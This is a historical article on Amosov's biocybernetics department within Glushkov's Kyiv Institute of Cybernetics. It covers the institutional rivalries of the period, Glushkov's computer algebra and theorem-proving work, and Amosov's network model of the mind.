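# Nikolai Amosov and Victor Glushkov: biocybernetics at the Kyiv Institute of Cybernetics

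## How Amosov's department came into Glushkov's institute

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon who wanted to model the human mind on a computer. Victor Glushkov (1923–1982) was an algebraist who founded the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, the capital of Soviet Ukraine, and directed it until his death. Amosov ran the institute's department of biological cybernetics until 1990, while also running his surgical clinic. But the department began in a different institute, among people who were trying to set up an institute to compete with Glushkov's.

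Cybernetics is the study of control and information processing in machines, animals and societies. The Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine's *Кібернетика* (2013) defines it as the science of how complex control systems obtain, store, transmit and transform information, and dates its emergence to the second half of the 1940s. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a set value and turns the heating on or off. Nerves and blood vessels keep blood pressure steady in much the same way, and a cyberneticist would try to describe both with the same mathematics. Biocybernetics is the branch that deals with living systems, from the regulation of the heart to thought. Soviet critics denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s, but by 1960 it was respectable, even fashionable. In Soviet usage, the word also covered what is now called artificial intelligence.

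Amosov came to cybernetics through engineering and surgery. The Amosov National Institute of Cardiovascular Surgery's *Меморіальний кабінет-музей академіка М.М. Амосова* (2024), a guide to the museum at the heart hospital he founded, recounts his life. He grew up in a village in northern Russia, where his mother was the only midwife for about 7,000 people. He trained first as a mechanic and ran shifts at a power station in Arkhangelsk, then took degrees in medicine in 1939 and, by correspondence, in engineering in 1940. He had hoped to do research in physiology, but the only postgraduate place available was in surgery. During the war he was the leading surgeon of a field hospital that took in more than 40,000 wounded. Afterwards he became known for lung operations in the provincial city of Bryansk. In 1952 he moved to Kyiv, where he began operating on hearts within a few years. He remained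 interested in physiology. As a young doctor he had kept notebooks of hypotheses about the mechanisms of thinking, and he returned to the subject in 1955, partly because he wanted a statistical way to find out why operations failed.

Glushkov was ten years younger than Amosov and came from pure mathematics. In 1955 he was finishing a doctorate at Moscow University, on leave from a forestry institute in the Urals where he headed the department of theoretical mechanics. The main source for what followed is *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, a transcript of recordings his daughter Olga made in hospital in January 1982, when he was dying. Boris Malinovsky, who first published parts of it, was a senior member of Glushkov's institute, so it reached print through someone on Glushkov's side. Glushkov recalls that he set out to turn the design of computers "from an art into a science" and later wanted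 to build machines that could reason.

### Two institutes and one subject

Glushkov owed his start in Kyiv to Boris Gnedenko, a probability theorist who directed the Ukrainian Academy's Institute of Mathematics. In 1955 the Soviet authorities decided to set up academic computing centres in several republics, and Gnedenko became responsible for the Ukrainian one. His institute took over what remained of the laboratory where Sergei Lebedev had built the MESM, a small electronic computer of 1950. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine*, it was the first of its kind in the USSR and continental Europe. Lebedev's best people were by then in Moscow, and at most forty staff were left. Four of them had the candidate's degree (roughly a PhD) and none had the higher doctorate.

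Glushkov first visited Kyiv in March 1956 and was living there by that summer. Gnedenko barred him from the laboratory three days a week so that he would have time to study. On 15 December 1957, the laboratory, which had about 120 employees, split off as the Computing Centre under Glushkov. Glushkov dated its renaming as the Institute of Cybernetics to February 1962. The Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine's *Кібернетики Інститут ім. В. Глушкова НАНУ* (2013) also gives 1962, but Samoilenko, Strok and Sukretny's *Хроніка* (2005), a chronicle of the Institute of Mathematics, gives 1961.

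The split left the two institutes on bad terms. Glushkov had lured away several of Gnedenko's mathematicians, and the institutes quarrelled over property, even the passenger cars. Glushkov also wanted Ekaterina Shkabara, one of the four candidates of science from Lebedev's laboratory, to leave. In his dictation, he describes her as a schemer who played colleagues off against one another, a weak researcher, and a turncoat who wrote against cybernetics while the authorities were attacking it and championed it once it began to win. He does credit her with finding Amosov, establishing contact with him and forming a department of biological cybernetics. She formed it at Gnedenko's institute, where she went after Glushkov decided she must leave his.

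Glushkov's portrait of Shkabara deserves some suspicion. Rugalenko (2024), in *К.О. Шкабара ‒ одна з головних розробниць МЕСМ*, describes her as Lebedev's closest assistant on the MESM and one of its main developers. Glushkov mentions, while complaining about something else, that people studied the machine from a book by Lebedev, Dashevsky and Shkabara. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that she "lacks education". By his own account, he spent a year and a half getting her and two others out of their jobs within the limits of the Labour Code, and he was rather proud of it. His story about Amosov is probably the most reliable thing he says about her, because he gained nothing by crediting a woman he disliked with founding one of his own departments.

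*Институт математики* (Mitropolsky and Strok, 1988), the official history of Gnedenko's old institute, gives separate evidence for where the department started. It lists a "laboratory for modelling higher nervous activity" under Amosov. "Higher nervous activity" was the standard Soviet term, inherited from Pavlov, for what the brain does in learning and thinking. Mitropolsky and Strok write that in this laboratory Gnedenko and Amosov initiated and led the building of one of the first diagnostic machines in the Soviet Union, which told heart defects apart by a large number of signs. They do not mention Shkabara in this connection. Their mention of Gnedenko carries some weight because Mitropolsky had no obvious reason to exaggerate Gnedenko's part. According to Glushkov, Mitropolsky and another deputy director had fought to remove Gnedenko from his post.

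The diagnostic machine may also explain why a probability theorist would want to work with a surgeon. Sorting patients by many uncertain signs is a statistical problem, and Amosov had the patients. According to the museum guide, diagnosis by punched card never justified itself, except by leaving a standardised case history that made the doctors' work easier.

The quarrel then became a contest over who would control cybernetics in Kyiv. According to Glushkov, the party bureau at the Institute of Mathematics had declared Gnedenko incompetent, and Gnedenko and Shkabara responded by campaigning for a separate Institute of Cybernetics. They argued that Glushkov ran a computing centre and that the wider subject needed its own institute. The newspaper *Vecherniy Kyiv* began to run articles. Glushkov saw the campaign as an attempt to reduce him to "a calculating station" and take his best people.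 He replied that an Institute of Cybernetics already existed, namely his, and that he was happy to discuss strengthening it.

His opponents had a point about the name. The government resolution had called for a computing centre, and the architects had planned room for only 400 people because they assumed that it would remain one. Glushkov answered that cybernetic problems had been among the centre's tasks from the beginning. In the dictation he blurs the issue, and takes his own side of the argument for granted, by saying that "the Institute of Cybernetics" came into being on 15 December 1957, more than four years before it had that name.

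Glushkov volunteers that V. Dashevsky did most of the work on the "Kyiv", the computer that the laboratory was building when Glushkov arrived, and that he himself contributed almost nothing. But he insists that Gnedenko and Shkabara contributed even less. Mitropolsky and Strok, however, write that the work began in 1956 under Gnedenko's direction and finished under Glushkov's, so Glushkov's account of Gnedenko's achievements needs corroboration.

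The Science Department of the Ukrainian Central Committee and the Academy's party committee settled the dispute by deciding that cybernetics should develop at Glushkov's establishment. Both had been helping him with construction, hiring and residence permits since he arrived, so the decision can hardly have surprised anyone. Gnedenko resigned after what Glushkov calls "some stormy meetings" and left for Moscow State University, where he headed a laboratory under the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Shkabara moved to the Institute of Physiology, and Amosov's department went to Glushkov.

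Relations cannot have been entirely hostile. In 1960 a cybernetics section started in Kyiv with members from both institutes. In its first year Gnedenko spoke there on cybernetics and biology, and Glushkov on the work of his Computing Centre. Amosov's subject in the section's public lecture series was cybernetics and medicine. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who had named the field, lectured to the section that July.

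### The date of the move

Glushkov gives no date for the transfer, and the dates in other sources conflict. Mitropolsky and Strok mention Amosov's laboratory in a passage describing the Institute of Mathematics in 1957. According to the museum guide and the Bogomolets medical university in Kyiv (BNMU, 2014), Amosov headed the department at the Institute of Cybernetics from 1959 to 1990, but no institute of that name existed in 1959. Glushkov places the transfer after Gnedenko's departure, which puts it in 1960 at the earliest, since Gnedenko was still lecturing in Kyiv that year.

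These accounts fit together most easily if Amosov became head under Gnedenko in 1959 and later biographers credited his whole time as head to the institute where he ended up. 1957 looks too early because, if Glushkov has the sequence right, Shkabara moved to the Institute of Mathematics only after the Computing Centre had separated from it in mid-December. Mitropolsky and Strok may have been imprecise about which year they were describing.

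### Heart-lung machine, valves, pressure chamber

Amosov was working with Glushkov's people before the transfer. Glushkov says the Institute of Mathematics "had no base", while the Computing Centre had small workshops. These built Amosov a heart-lung machine, which pumps and oxygenates the blood so that a surgeon can open a stopped heart. Glushkov claims it was the first in the USSR to be used in heart operations. He says his institute then made artificial valves for Amosov, started treatment in a pressure chamber and put up a building on its own grounds for Amosov's laboratory.

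According to the museum guide, Amosov first saw a heart-lung machine at work in the autumn of 1957, at a surgical congress in Mexico. He could not buy one, so he spent his pocket money on latex tubing and on heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. Back in Kyiv, he designed his own machine with a doctor, a technician and two engineers. In 1958, after experiments on dogs, his team operated on a patient who had no other hope, but the operation failed. They went back to animal experiments for two years. Their first successful operation was early in 1960, on a boy with tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects present from birth.

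The guide dates the first Soviet operation of this kind to 1958 and describes Amosov as "one of the first" in the country to bring the method into surgery. Staff at a museum devoted to Amosov would have good reason to write "the first" if they believed it. The guide doesn't name the surgeon in the 1958 operation, which leaves a slight possibility that it was Amosov's own failed attempt and that Glushkov's version is right, but nothing in the text suggests this.

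It is less clear who built the machine. In a passage that the guide reproduces, Amosov recalls that he designed it and a factory made it. He was pleased that his engineering degree had finally been useful. Glushkov says his institute made it. The factory and the institute could have shared the work or built different versions, but neither man mentions the other's contribution.

The discrepancy is wider for the valves. According to the guide, Amosov toured American clinics in 1962 and then worked with an engineer, Yu. M. Krivchikov, on valves with nylon leaflets. He implanted the first in January 1963 and performed eleven such operations. The immediate results were excellent, but the leaflets soon calcified and the patients needed new valves. In 1965 he introduced a hemispherical valve with a fabric-covered ring to prevent clots. The compilers credit a chemical plant in the Russian town of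 Kirovo-Chepetsk with all the development and bench testing, and do not mention Glushkov's workshops. The workshops may have made early parts or prototypes, or Glushkov, looking back over twenty years, may have counted all of the Amosov group's work as the institute's own.

The link between the pressure chamber and the cybernetics laboratory is firmer, because Amosov himself describes it. The chamber measured two metres by one and a half and was meant for experiments and operations on patients suffering from lack of oxygen. Physiologists from the cybernetics laboratory used it to work on dogs, and doctors treated patients in it three or four times. It ran on oxygen at up to two atmospheres, which Amosov calls a gross error by the manufacturer. In the summer of 1963 a spark, apparently from an electrical measuring instrument inside, set off an explosive fire. Two young women who were running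 the experiment died of their burns within hours. A prosecutor came, but the case never reached court. Amosov blamed himself for not looking into the safety rules and wrote decades later that he had not forgiven himself. Glushkov lists the chamber among his institute's services to Amosov but does not mention the explosion.

According to the museum guide, the department grew out of a physiology laboratory where surgeons rehearsed operations with the heart-lung machine, and which engineers and mathematicians joined later. This account ties the department's beginnings to the clinic. Glushkov's building on the institute's grounds seems to be a later stage of the same development. Most likely the animal work started among the surgeons while the department formally belonged to Gnedenko, and moved to the institute's grounds when Glushkov could house it. However, Glushkov does not say what year the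 building dates from.

### Director and department head

Glushkov believed that an institute covering so many subjects should be run by what he called "decentralized responsibility". He gave each area to a manager, judged the manager by overall results, and did not intervene even when he thought the manager was making mistakes. His example was the allocation of flats, which carried real power in a Soviet institute and which he had assigned to his deputy, V. S. Mikhalevich. When a disappointed employee complained to him, Glushkov would not reopen the case. Mikhalevich had spent an hour and a half on it, and if a director overturned such decisions after a five-minute conversation, his subordinates would soon stop managing. If Glushkov saw a pattern of mistakes, he would discuss the general approach with Mikhalevich. He applied the same principle to penalties. The person who had committed an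 offence took the blame for it, and the manager answered only for choosing and training staff badly.

Glushkov did not always follow this principle. When T. P. Marjanovich, who had six people and eight commissioned projects, asked how he was supposed to deliver them all, Glushkov told him to write a general simulation language instead. But Glushkov had strong views on computing. He reports no such intervention with Amosov, who had a clinic and a reputation that did not depend on the institute.

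Glushkov also held that nobody should undertake long-term research unless it broke down into stages that were each useful on their own. Amosov wanted to simulate the whole mind of a person living in society, including feelings. Glushkov housed the project even though it did not obviously meet his rule. *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department* describes the 1965 book in which Amosov set out the idea as the founding text for generations of his staff.

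By 1982 the institute had sixty doctors of science, whereas Lebedev's old laboratory had had none, and Glushkov had grouped its departments into sectors, which covered economic, biological and medical cybernetics. Amosov's staff worked on the body's regulating systems, from blood chemistry to the cortex, and also on artificial intelligence, personality, models of society and humanity's global problems. Twenty of them defended dissertations under him, including six for the higher doctorate. In 1978 he and his team won a Ukrainian State Prize for biocybernetics.

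Glushkov had much higher official standing than Amosov. He joined the Communist Party in 1958, became a full member of the Ukrainian Academy in 1961 and its vice-president in 1962, and later sat on the Ukrainian Central Committee. Amosov stayed out of the party. He became a full member of the Academy only in 1969, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's entry *Amosov, Nikolai*.

Little record survives of direct dealings between Amosov and Glushkov beyond Glushkov's few lines about equipment. On 9 and 10 January 1982, when Glushkov went through the institute's research line by line, he named the people responsible for automated proof, image recognition, speech and robots, and Amosov was not among them. The omission is weak evidence of contempt, because Glushkov was very ill, was talking mostly about work he had started himself, and made a principle of leaving people alone, so he might not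 have had much to report. The museum guide's chapter on Amosov's cybernetics mentions Glushkov only as part of the institute's present name, and the friends the compilers list are surgeons and writers. The two seem to have had a workable arrangement without being especially close.

In July 1982, a few months after Glushkov's death, Amosov gave up surgery because too many patients were dying, and turned to cybernetics full time. Early that autumn he happened to meet Borys Paton, the president of the Academy, on a train. Paton told him that he had gone mad and that cybernetics had more words than deeds. Three months after stopping, Amosov was operating again, at first once a week.

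## Glushkov's programme: computers that reason in formal languages

Glushkov believed that a digital computer could, in principle, reproduce any human thought. His argument depends on a very broad definition of a word. *Introduction to Cybernetics* (Glushkov, 1964), a textbook that grew partly out of his Kyiv lectures, defines an alphabet as any finite set of symbols and a word as any finite string of them, even a meaningless one. A whole book is one word if spaces and punctuation marks count as letters, and so is "69 + 72" if the plus sign counts as a letter.

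Glushkov calls anything that matches input words with output words an alphabetic operator. Addition is one, since it turns "69 + 72" into "141". Translation turns one text, treated as a very long word, into another. Because a text has many good translations, the operator picks at random from the acceptable ones. A chess player turns the notation for one position into the notation for the next. Glushkov also lists orchestrating a melody and planning production as examples.

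Glushkov argues that even continuous sights and sounds can be written in a finite alphabet, because no real instrument, including the eye, registers infinitely fine detail. If an eye can distinguish n points and m levels of brightness at each point, then at any instant it receives one of mⁿ possible pictures, and each picture can count as a letter. The eye also misses very fast changes, so time can be divided into small steps, and a minute of seeing becomes a word with one letter per step. Glushkov puts the size of this alphabet at a one followed by several thousand zeros, but it is still finite, and strings of 0s and 1s can encode any finite alphabet.

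In this scheme, an algorithm is an alphabetic operator together with a finite list of rules for carrying it out. Some rules may call for a random choice with set probabilities. Others may change the rules themselves, so that the response to a word depends on the words that came before it. Glushkov represents an algorithm with changing rules as a pair of algorithms, one that processes the input and one that changes the first.

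The CIA report *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (1964) summarises how Glushkov applied all this to the brain. His "informational model" describes a system only by how it turns input words into output words. The brain may follow infinitely many rules, but Glushkov thought that a model with enough of the essential ones would eventually behave as the brain does at the level of information. With a suitable program, which may include random and rule-changing instructions, a digital computer can carry out any transformation of words. He called this "algorithmic universality", and it means that computers can in theory model any thought process.

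The weak point is "enough of the essential ones". Universality means that a computer can follow any rules that somebody writes down, but not that anybody can find the rules of thinking, or that the list would be short enough to use. For a finite set of inputs there is always a trivial algorithm, a table that pairs each input with its output. Glushkov concedes that such a table may be too cumbersome to use, but sets the problem aside because he is only asking what is possible in theory.

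He seems to have kept the two questions apart in practice. In the late 1950s, enthusiasts were promising that machines would translate better than professionals within five years. Glushkov later said he had made no such predictions, perhaps because he had studied philosophy. Pikhorovich and Samarsky (2022), in *Еволюція філософських та соціально-економічних поглядів академіка В. М. Глушкова*, quote the remark with approval, but they think his theory of mind was naive. In their view, he shared a prejudice of his time, that consciousness is a function of the individual brain, when thinking belongs to human practice as a whole. They temper this criticism because he wanted to model thought in order to automate it, which brings practice back into his account. Their objection counts against the idea that copying one brain would capture all of thinking, but it is weaker against the argument about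 words, since whatever a whole society does with information would also be an alphabetic operator.

### From algebra to proof

A small piece of algebra shows what reasoning by rewriting looks like. Suppose a machine has three rules: (A + B)·C may become A·C + B·C, 1·A may become A, and A + B − B may become A. It can then simplify an expression like this:

(x + 1)·x − x

x·x + 1·x − x

x·x + x − x

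x·x

The machine only has to match patterns and replace them, without any concept of what a number is. But the first step made the expression longer, and with more rules, a program that applied them indiscriminately could keep returning to the same expressions, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing which rule to use next.

Glushkov made the automation of mathematical reasoning the top priority in his work on artificial intelligence, with algebra as the first stage and proof as the next. He required every stage of long-range research to be useful in itself, and he refused small jobs, however many customers they had, if he could not see what they would lead to. Computer algebra met both requirements, because engineers would buy a machine that did algebra, and a machine that proved theorems would also need algebra.

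The programme produced the MIR series of computers, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "machine for engineering calculations". The centenary tribute *Пионер информатики и кибернетики* (Kitov, 2023) dates MIR-1 to 1965 and MIR-2 to 1969. MIR-2 was no bigger than a desk and had a screen that the user could write on with an electronic pen. Glushkov's team, which included the mathematician A. A. Letichevsky, developed its language, Analitik. Glushkov recalled that the machine solved definite and indefinite integrals and found difficult substitutions by itself, which not every lecturer in a mathematics department could have done. He gives no examples or success rates, so it is hard to know how often it succeeded.

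The hardware was also unusual. John von Neumann's design principles of the 1940s called for the simplest possible machine language, so programmers or their software had to translate everything into it. Glushkov thought this made sense when every digit of an arithmetic unit needed at least one vacuum tube. He expected microelectronics to make components so cheap that it would be worth building a more complicated machine whose own language was close to the one people wrote in. By his account, everybody criticised the idea, including Lebedev. MIR-1 won a State Prize in 1969 with the support of the mathematicians on the committee, but not the computer engineers.

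Even on its designers' side, MIR was seen as a fairly limited success. In *Recursive Machines And Computing Technology*, Glushkov, Myasnikov and colleagues (1974) cite it as evidence that raising the level of a machine's internal language works. They add that such projects usually build an ordinary programming language into the hardware, and that small machines need still simpler languages, mostly for calculation. These languages also run one step at a time, which limits how much speed a machine can gain by working in parallel.

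Proofs also work by rewriting. In his textbook, Glushkov proves that if "A or B" is false, then A is false. He uses a notation devised by the logician Gerhard Gentzen, in which an arrow means that if everything on its left is true, at least one thing on its right is true. Moving a statement across the arrow adds or removes a "not".

| Line | What the machine did |
|---|---|
| not (A or B) → not A | wrote the theorem with an arrow |
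| → not A, (A or B) | moved the left side across and dropped its "not" |
| A → (A or B) | moved "not A" across and dropped its "not" |
| A → A, B | split the "or" |

The letter A now appears on both sides, so the last line is obviously true. The lines form a proof of the theorem when read from the bottom up.

The example illustrates a method of the logician Hao Wang, whose results Glushkov reports in detail. Wang's first program ran on an IBM 704 and proved all 220 theorems of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") in the opening chapters of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The proofs took about three minutes, or 37 including the time to read in data and print results. A second program proved 139 of 158 theorems in predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some". An improved version proved 350 theorems in eight and a half minutes.

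No procedure can decide every formula of predicate logic, and Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Glushkov thought useful machines were still possible. Mathematicians also work in fields where no general procedure exists, using a finite and often fairly small number of techniques. The task was to formalise those techniques and accept occasional failures.

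Glushkov also replied, more speculatively, that the limits on fixed algorithms need not apply to a machine that learns from its surroundings, if those surroundings do not themselves follow an algorithm. In his example, the outside world supplies two lists in order of length, one of all the true formulas and one of all the false ones, and the machine waits until the formula it is checking appears. The example is odd because the lists already contain every answer. Glushkov says the outside world might provide only part of the solution, but he doesn't explain why the real world would provide any of it.

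Wang had tried to make a program pick out interesting theorems, but it printed far too many dull ones. Glushkov suggested that a good theorem is short to state but has no short proof. The machine would add each such theorem to its axioms, recalculate how hard the others are to prove, discard those that have become easy, and repeat. He thought people build up a theory in much the same way.

By 1982 Glushkov had concluded that classical mathematical logic was unsuitable for automated proof, and his group was developing what he called "practical mathematical logic" instead. He doesn't explain why in the dictation, but judging by the textbook, he probably objected to the length of classical procedures rather than the correctness of classical logic. Logicians had usually designed decision procedures to show that a procedure existed, without caring how long it took, and most of these led to hopelessly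 long constructions. Blindly searching all possible proofs didn't work either, since the number of possibilities soon became too large for any computer. Glushkov planned to get the new language working as software and then build it into a machine, as he had with MIR, but less than a month before his death the proof machine was still only "in prospect".

Glushkov was scornful of other people's attempts to revise logic. He criticised Shkabara, who had brought Amosov into cybernetics, partly for believing that a logic of "yes", "no" and "maybe" could solve the problem of artificial intelligence. According to Kitov, Glushkov's own algebra of algorithms used three-valued logical conditions. He used them to describe programs, not to explain intelligence, so his criticism wasn't quite hypocritical, but her idea was perhaps less rudimentary than he suggested.

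### Sentences, print and the missing arm

Glushkov wanted people eventually to talk to machines in ordinary language. As an early step, he and A. A. Stogniy, his first postgraduate student at Kyiv University, had a program in 1962 that took in a stream of Russian sentences and built a network showing which words went together. It could reject "The chair stands on the ceiling", which is grammatical but contradicts how the world works. Presumably the network connected chairs with standing, but not with standing on ceilings. Glushkov devised the algorithms and Stogniy wrote the programs.

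Glushkov presented the work that year in Munich, at the congress of the International Federation for Information Processing. He recalled that it caused a sensation among the Americans, who "had nothing like it". This is his own account from twenty years later, though his textbook confirms that he was working on teaching machines to recognise meaning. The project then "withered away". Stogniy moved to pattern recognition, Glushkov switched Letichevsky to automated proof, and nobody connected the program to machine translation, as Glushkov thought they should have. He blamed a shortage of people and of his own time. It may also have mattered that, unlike the work on algebra, this project had no customer waiting for a product.

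The work on vision did lead to a product. Nobody in Kyiv could take the subject on, so Glushkov recruited V. A. Kovalevsky from Kharkiv and, following his rule about useful stages, asked for a machine that read typed letters and numbers. Kovalevsky's method compared each unknown character with standard ones, shifted and altered in every permitted way, and chose the closest match. The CIA wrote that the machine had reportedly failed on only 2 of 35,000 numbers typed on a portable typewriter, even though some were half-printed or distorted. The agency relied mainly on published Soviet literature, so this is probably the developers' own figure.

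The institute built five or eight of the machines. They were accurate but cost too much to compete with punched cards, and were used only for special purposes. Glushkov had also designed a more general reader, which scanned an image with a cathode-ray tube and compared a description of the image with stored descriptions. He admitted that it was needlessly cumbersome for letters and digits, but recommended it for complicated outlines and shaded pictures.

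Glushkov also studied machines that learn to recognise images. The perceptron, an early neural network devised by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, learns to sort images when a teacher corrects it. Rosenblatt had also considered what it would do without a teacher, reinforcing its own answers. Glushkov proved that some simple perceptrons can never change their initial classification in this way, and that others very probably won't if their initial responses are strong enough. He offered these results as counterexamples to Rosenblatt, whose arguments he found too qualitative. His results apply only to particular small networks without a teacher, not to neural networks in general.

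Glushkov's attempt to build a robot arm failed. In 1959 he commissioned a mechanical hand on a cart that would travel along a control panel, flip switches, turn knobs and read the dials with very simple vision. He could not find anyone who liked working with mechanics, so he gave the job to Parkhomenko, the head of the operations department, who needed some scientific work and, according to Glushkov, was no good for anything else. Glushkov believed that with high-quality workshops the institute could have had a hand by 1963, before anyone else in the world. In 1982 the arm was still a bottleneck, although by then V. Rybak was working on robots with defence factories. Kitov lists an "eye–hand" system among the institute's pioneering work in artificial intelligence. He may mean a later project, but Glushkov claimed no such success.

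Glushkov more or less recognised that robots fitted the rule about useful stages poorly. The reading machine was useful without an arm, but a team building a robot might solve vision and hearing and then get stuck on the movement of the fingers. He thought the robot would then be useless both in practice and as research.

### Whether algebra counts as intelligence

MIR-2 was the programme's best result, but mathematicians had worked out the rules of algebra long before there were computers, and a machine that applies them seems only to be following instructions. Glushkov accepted much of this objection. He called MIR-2's abilities "still a primitive artificial intelligence" and agreed that common sense does not recognise a transcription of old formal methods as intelligence. He did think the integrals looked impressive, because the machine had to find the right substitution itself.

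That reply is reasonable but incomplete. The rules of integration determine which steps are allowed, and a person who chooses the useful one gets credit for skill. But the programmers may also have supplied the method for choosing, which Glushkov doesn't describe. A machine that found interesting theorems nobody had thought of would have answered the objection much better, but he never achieved this.

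Neural networks now write proofs of research-level theorems, and formal proof software such as Lean checks them. The software still works in Glushkov's way, applying fixed rules to symbols, but the networks search for proofs using what they have learned.

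## Amosov's programme: a network model of the mind and the robots built on it

Glushkov had started with a task in algebra that mathematicians already understood, but Amosov started with a hypothesis about how the human brain processes information. He proposed it in 1964 and published it in 1965 as a book, *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind*. According to the department's own history, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, he wanted to simulate the whole mind of a social being, so he did not treat memory, perception or learning separately.

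Amosov explained the mechanism to general readers in *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modelling of Complex Systems", 1968), a 15-kopeck booklet. He wrote there that an animal sees everything but mainly recognises what worries or interests it. If so, a model of perception must also include the animal's fears and appetites, which may be why he wouldn't study perception on its own.

Amosov agreed with Glushkov that the physical material of a mind was not essential. Living things consist mainly of proteins, but he thought engineers could in principle reproduce their programmes of movement, growth and adaptation using different physical processes. Like Glushkov, he described perception in terms of alphabets and words. But Glushkov's letters were fixed symbols that rules operated on, whereas Amosov's could be more or less active and could suppress one another.

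### How the network works

Amosov's group came to call its design an M-network. Each node stands for something, such as an object, quality, feeling or action, and has a level of activity that rises and falls. This activity serves as short-term memory, while long-term memory lies in the links between nodes, which carry activity more easily with use and fade without it.

The nodes form levels. In one of Amosov's diagrams, four active receptors excite two nodes on the second level, and these excite a single node on the third, which represents the whole picture. Other nodes respond to events in a certain order, as a reader recognises a word from its letters. The beginning of a familiar sequence is enough to excite the node for the whole, which is how Amosov explained foresight. The system loses detail at higher levels because many similar pictures excite the same node. He considered this loss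 unavoidable, since no memory could store everything a person sees.

Actions run in the opposite direction. A node for a complicated action excites nodes for simpler movements, and these drive the muscles. Receptors in the muscles send signals back so the brain can compare the movement with the expected one. While one version of an action is under way, inhibition stops the others from interrupting it.

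Feelings influence which action comes first. Some, such as hunger, start in the body, and others, such as fear, usually start with something outside it. The sight of an object is linked to several possible actions, and a feeling makes one of them easier to excite.

So many nodes active at once could produce chaos. Amosov therefore supposed that the cortex had an "amplification-inhibition system", with a central station and branches throughout the network. At each moment it strengthens one node, usually the most active, and inhibits all the others. He identified this with attention and called it the first stage of consciousness. The inhibited nodes go on processing information about less important matters, in case these become urgent. He explained the subconscious as this continued processing, not as a separate part of the brain.

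The booklet explains how to calculate a network, but it has no formula for the activity of a node in the brain. The modeller divides time into short intervals, treats conditions as constant within each, and works out every node's output at the end of the interval. The following example uses this procedure with an invented rule and numbers. A shepherd sees a wolf near a sheep. At each step, every node keeps half its activity and adds, for each incoming link, the sending node's previous activity multiplied by the link's strength. The links are wolf to fear (0.5), wolf to running away (0.2), fear to running away (0.8) and sheep to guarding (0.5). To keep the arithmetic short, the amplification-inhibition system acts only once, at the end, when it doubles the activity of the strongest node and halves that of the rest.

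| Node | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | After amplification and inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sheep | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Fear | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Run away | 0 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Guard the sheep | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

After the first step, guarding is ahead of running away by 3 to 1.6. But fear is now active too, and at the second step it raises running away above guarding, so the shepherd runs.

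Suppose years of practice had raised the link from sheep to guarding from 0.5 to 0.9. Guarding would then reach 5.4 and the shepherd would stay. Amosov thought upbringing worked roughly like this. Long training could make the actions society needs stronger than the instinctive ones, and even replace inborn feelings with acquired ones. He believed this ability of the cortex to override instinct had made society possible.

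In Amosov's scheme, a person can also try out actions before taking one, by imagining each in turn and remembering how strongly it excites a centre for pleasant feelings and another for unpleasant ones. The brain also contains models of other people, usually those close to the person, and their imagined feelings affect the same two centres. A shepherd might stay with the flock because he can picture its owner's face. The person then chooses the option with the most pleasant and least unpleasant feeling. Amosov doesn't explain how a person chooses when the most pleasant option is also the most unpleasant, which surely happens often.

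### A cool reception

According to the department's history, Soviet scientists reacted to Amosov's 1965 book in a "weakly aggressive" way, but nobody officially rejected it, which would certainly have happened five or ten years earlier. The traditional physiologists, who defended Pavlov's theories, had just lost much of a long argument, started by the physiologist Bernstein, in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"). Psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as information processing, although bookshops still shelved their work under "The Theory of Marxism-Leninism".

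Amosov also served five terms as a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, according to the centenary article *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013). The history suggests that being a deputy made his theories look ideologically acceptable. According to the museum guide, he liked to go to the edge of what was permitted in his public lectures, and his position gave him some protection from the KGB.

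These circumstances, including the opponents' fatigue and the seat in parliament, explain why the work could continue. They do not show whether anyone outside the department believed the theory, and they are not evidence that the brain has an amplification-inhibition system.

### From hypothesis to simulation

In the 1968 booklet, Amosov compared three ways of building a working model. In an electronic circuit, all the elements acted at the same time, as the parts of a brain do. But such a circuit was hard to build and even harder to teach. An ordinary program made of separate blocks could diagnose a disease, translate a text or even hold a "machine conversation", but he thought it poorly suited to modelling a living system as a whole. He preferred networks of the kind described above, calculated on a computer.

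Amosov disliked calling these networks "neural" because a node could also represent a heart, a liver or, in a model of society, a person. He also wanted to use models for control. A computer could test each step of a treatment on a model of the patient, then correct the model based on how the real patient responded. Amosov noted that Glushkov was proposing to manage the economy on the same principle. He seems to have approved, but he warned that nobody could plan an economy many years ahead, since inventions would change how things were made, and developments in ideology, art and science might change what people wanted. This is one of the few places where either man discusses the other's ideas.

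The group's main account of its simulations was a 1973 book, *Automata and Intelligent Behavior*, by Amosov, A. M. Kasatkin, L. M. Kasatkina and S. A. Talaev. Amosov still cited it in *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979). The US government published a translation of the first part as *Heuristic methods and artificial intelligence problem, USSR* (1974), a 137-page report sold to the public for three dollars.

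In 1973 the same four also published *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* with two colleagues, E. M. Kussul and V. D. Fomenko. The nodes of a semantic network have meanings, as they do in an M-network. The group modelled planning, decision making, the formation of complex concepts and the evaluation of situations, and described some experiments. In *Modeling of intelligence* (1974), Amosov hoped for models that would share the algorithmic structure of human intelligence and eventually surpass it.

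Such simulations could show that the hypothesis was definite enough to run on a computer, but hardly that people think this way, because the modellers chose the nodes and links themselves. Amosov openly acknowledged that in what he called heuristic modelling, the modeller sets the properties of each element "arbitrarily", guided by the hypothesis and available qualitative scientific knowledge. If the network doesn't settle into a steady state, the modeller changes the layout or the properties until it does, which Amosov wrote is easy with heuristic models.

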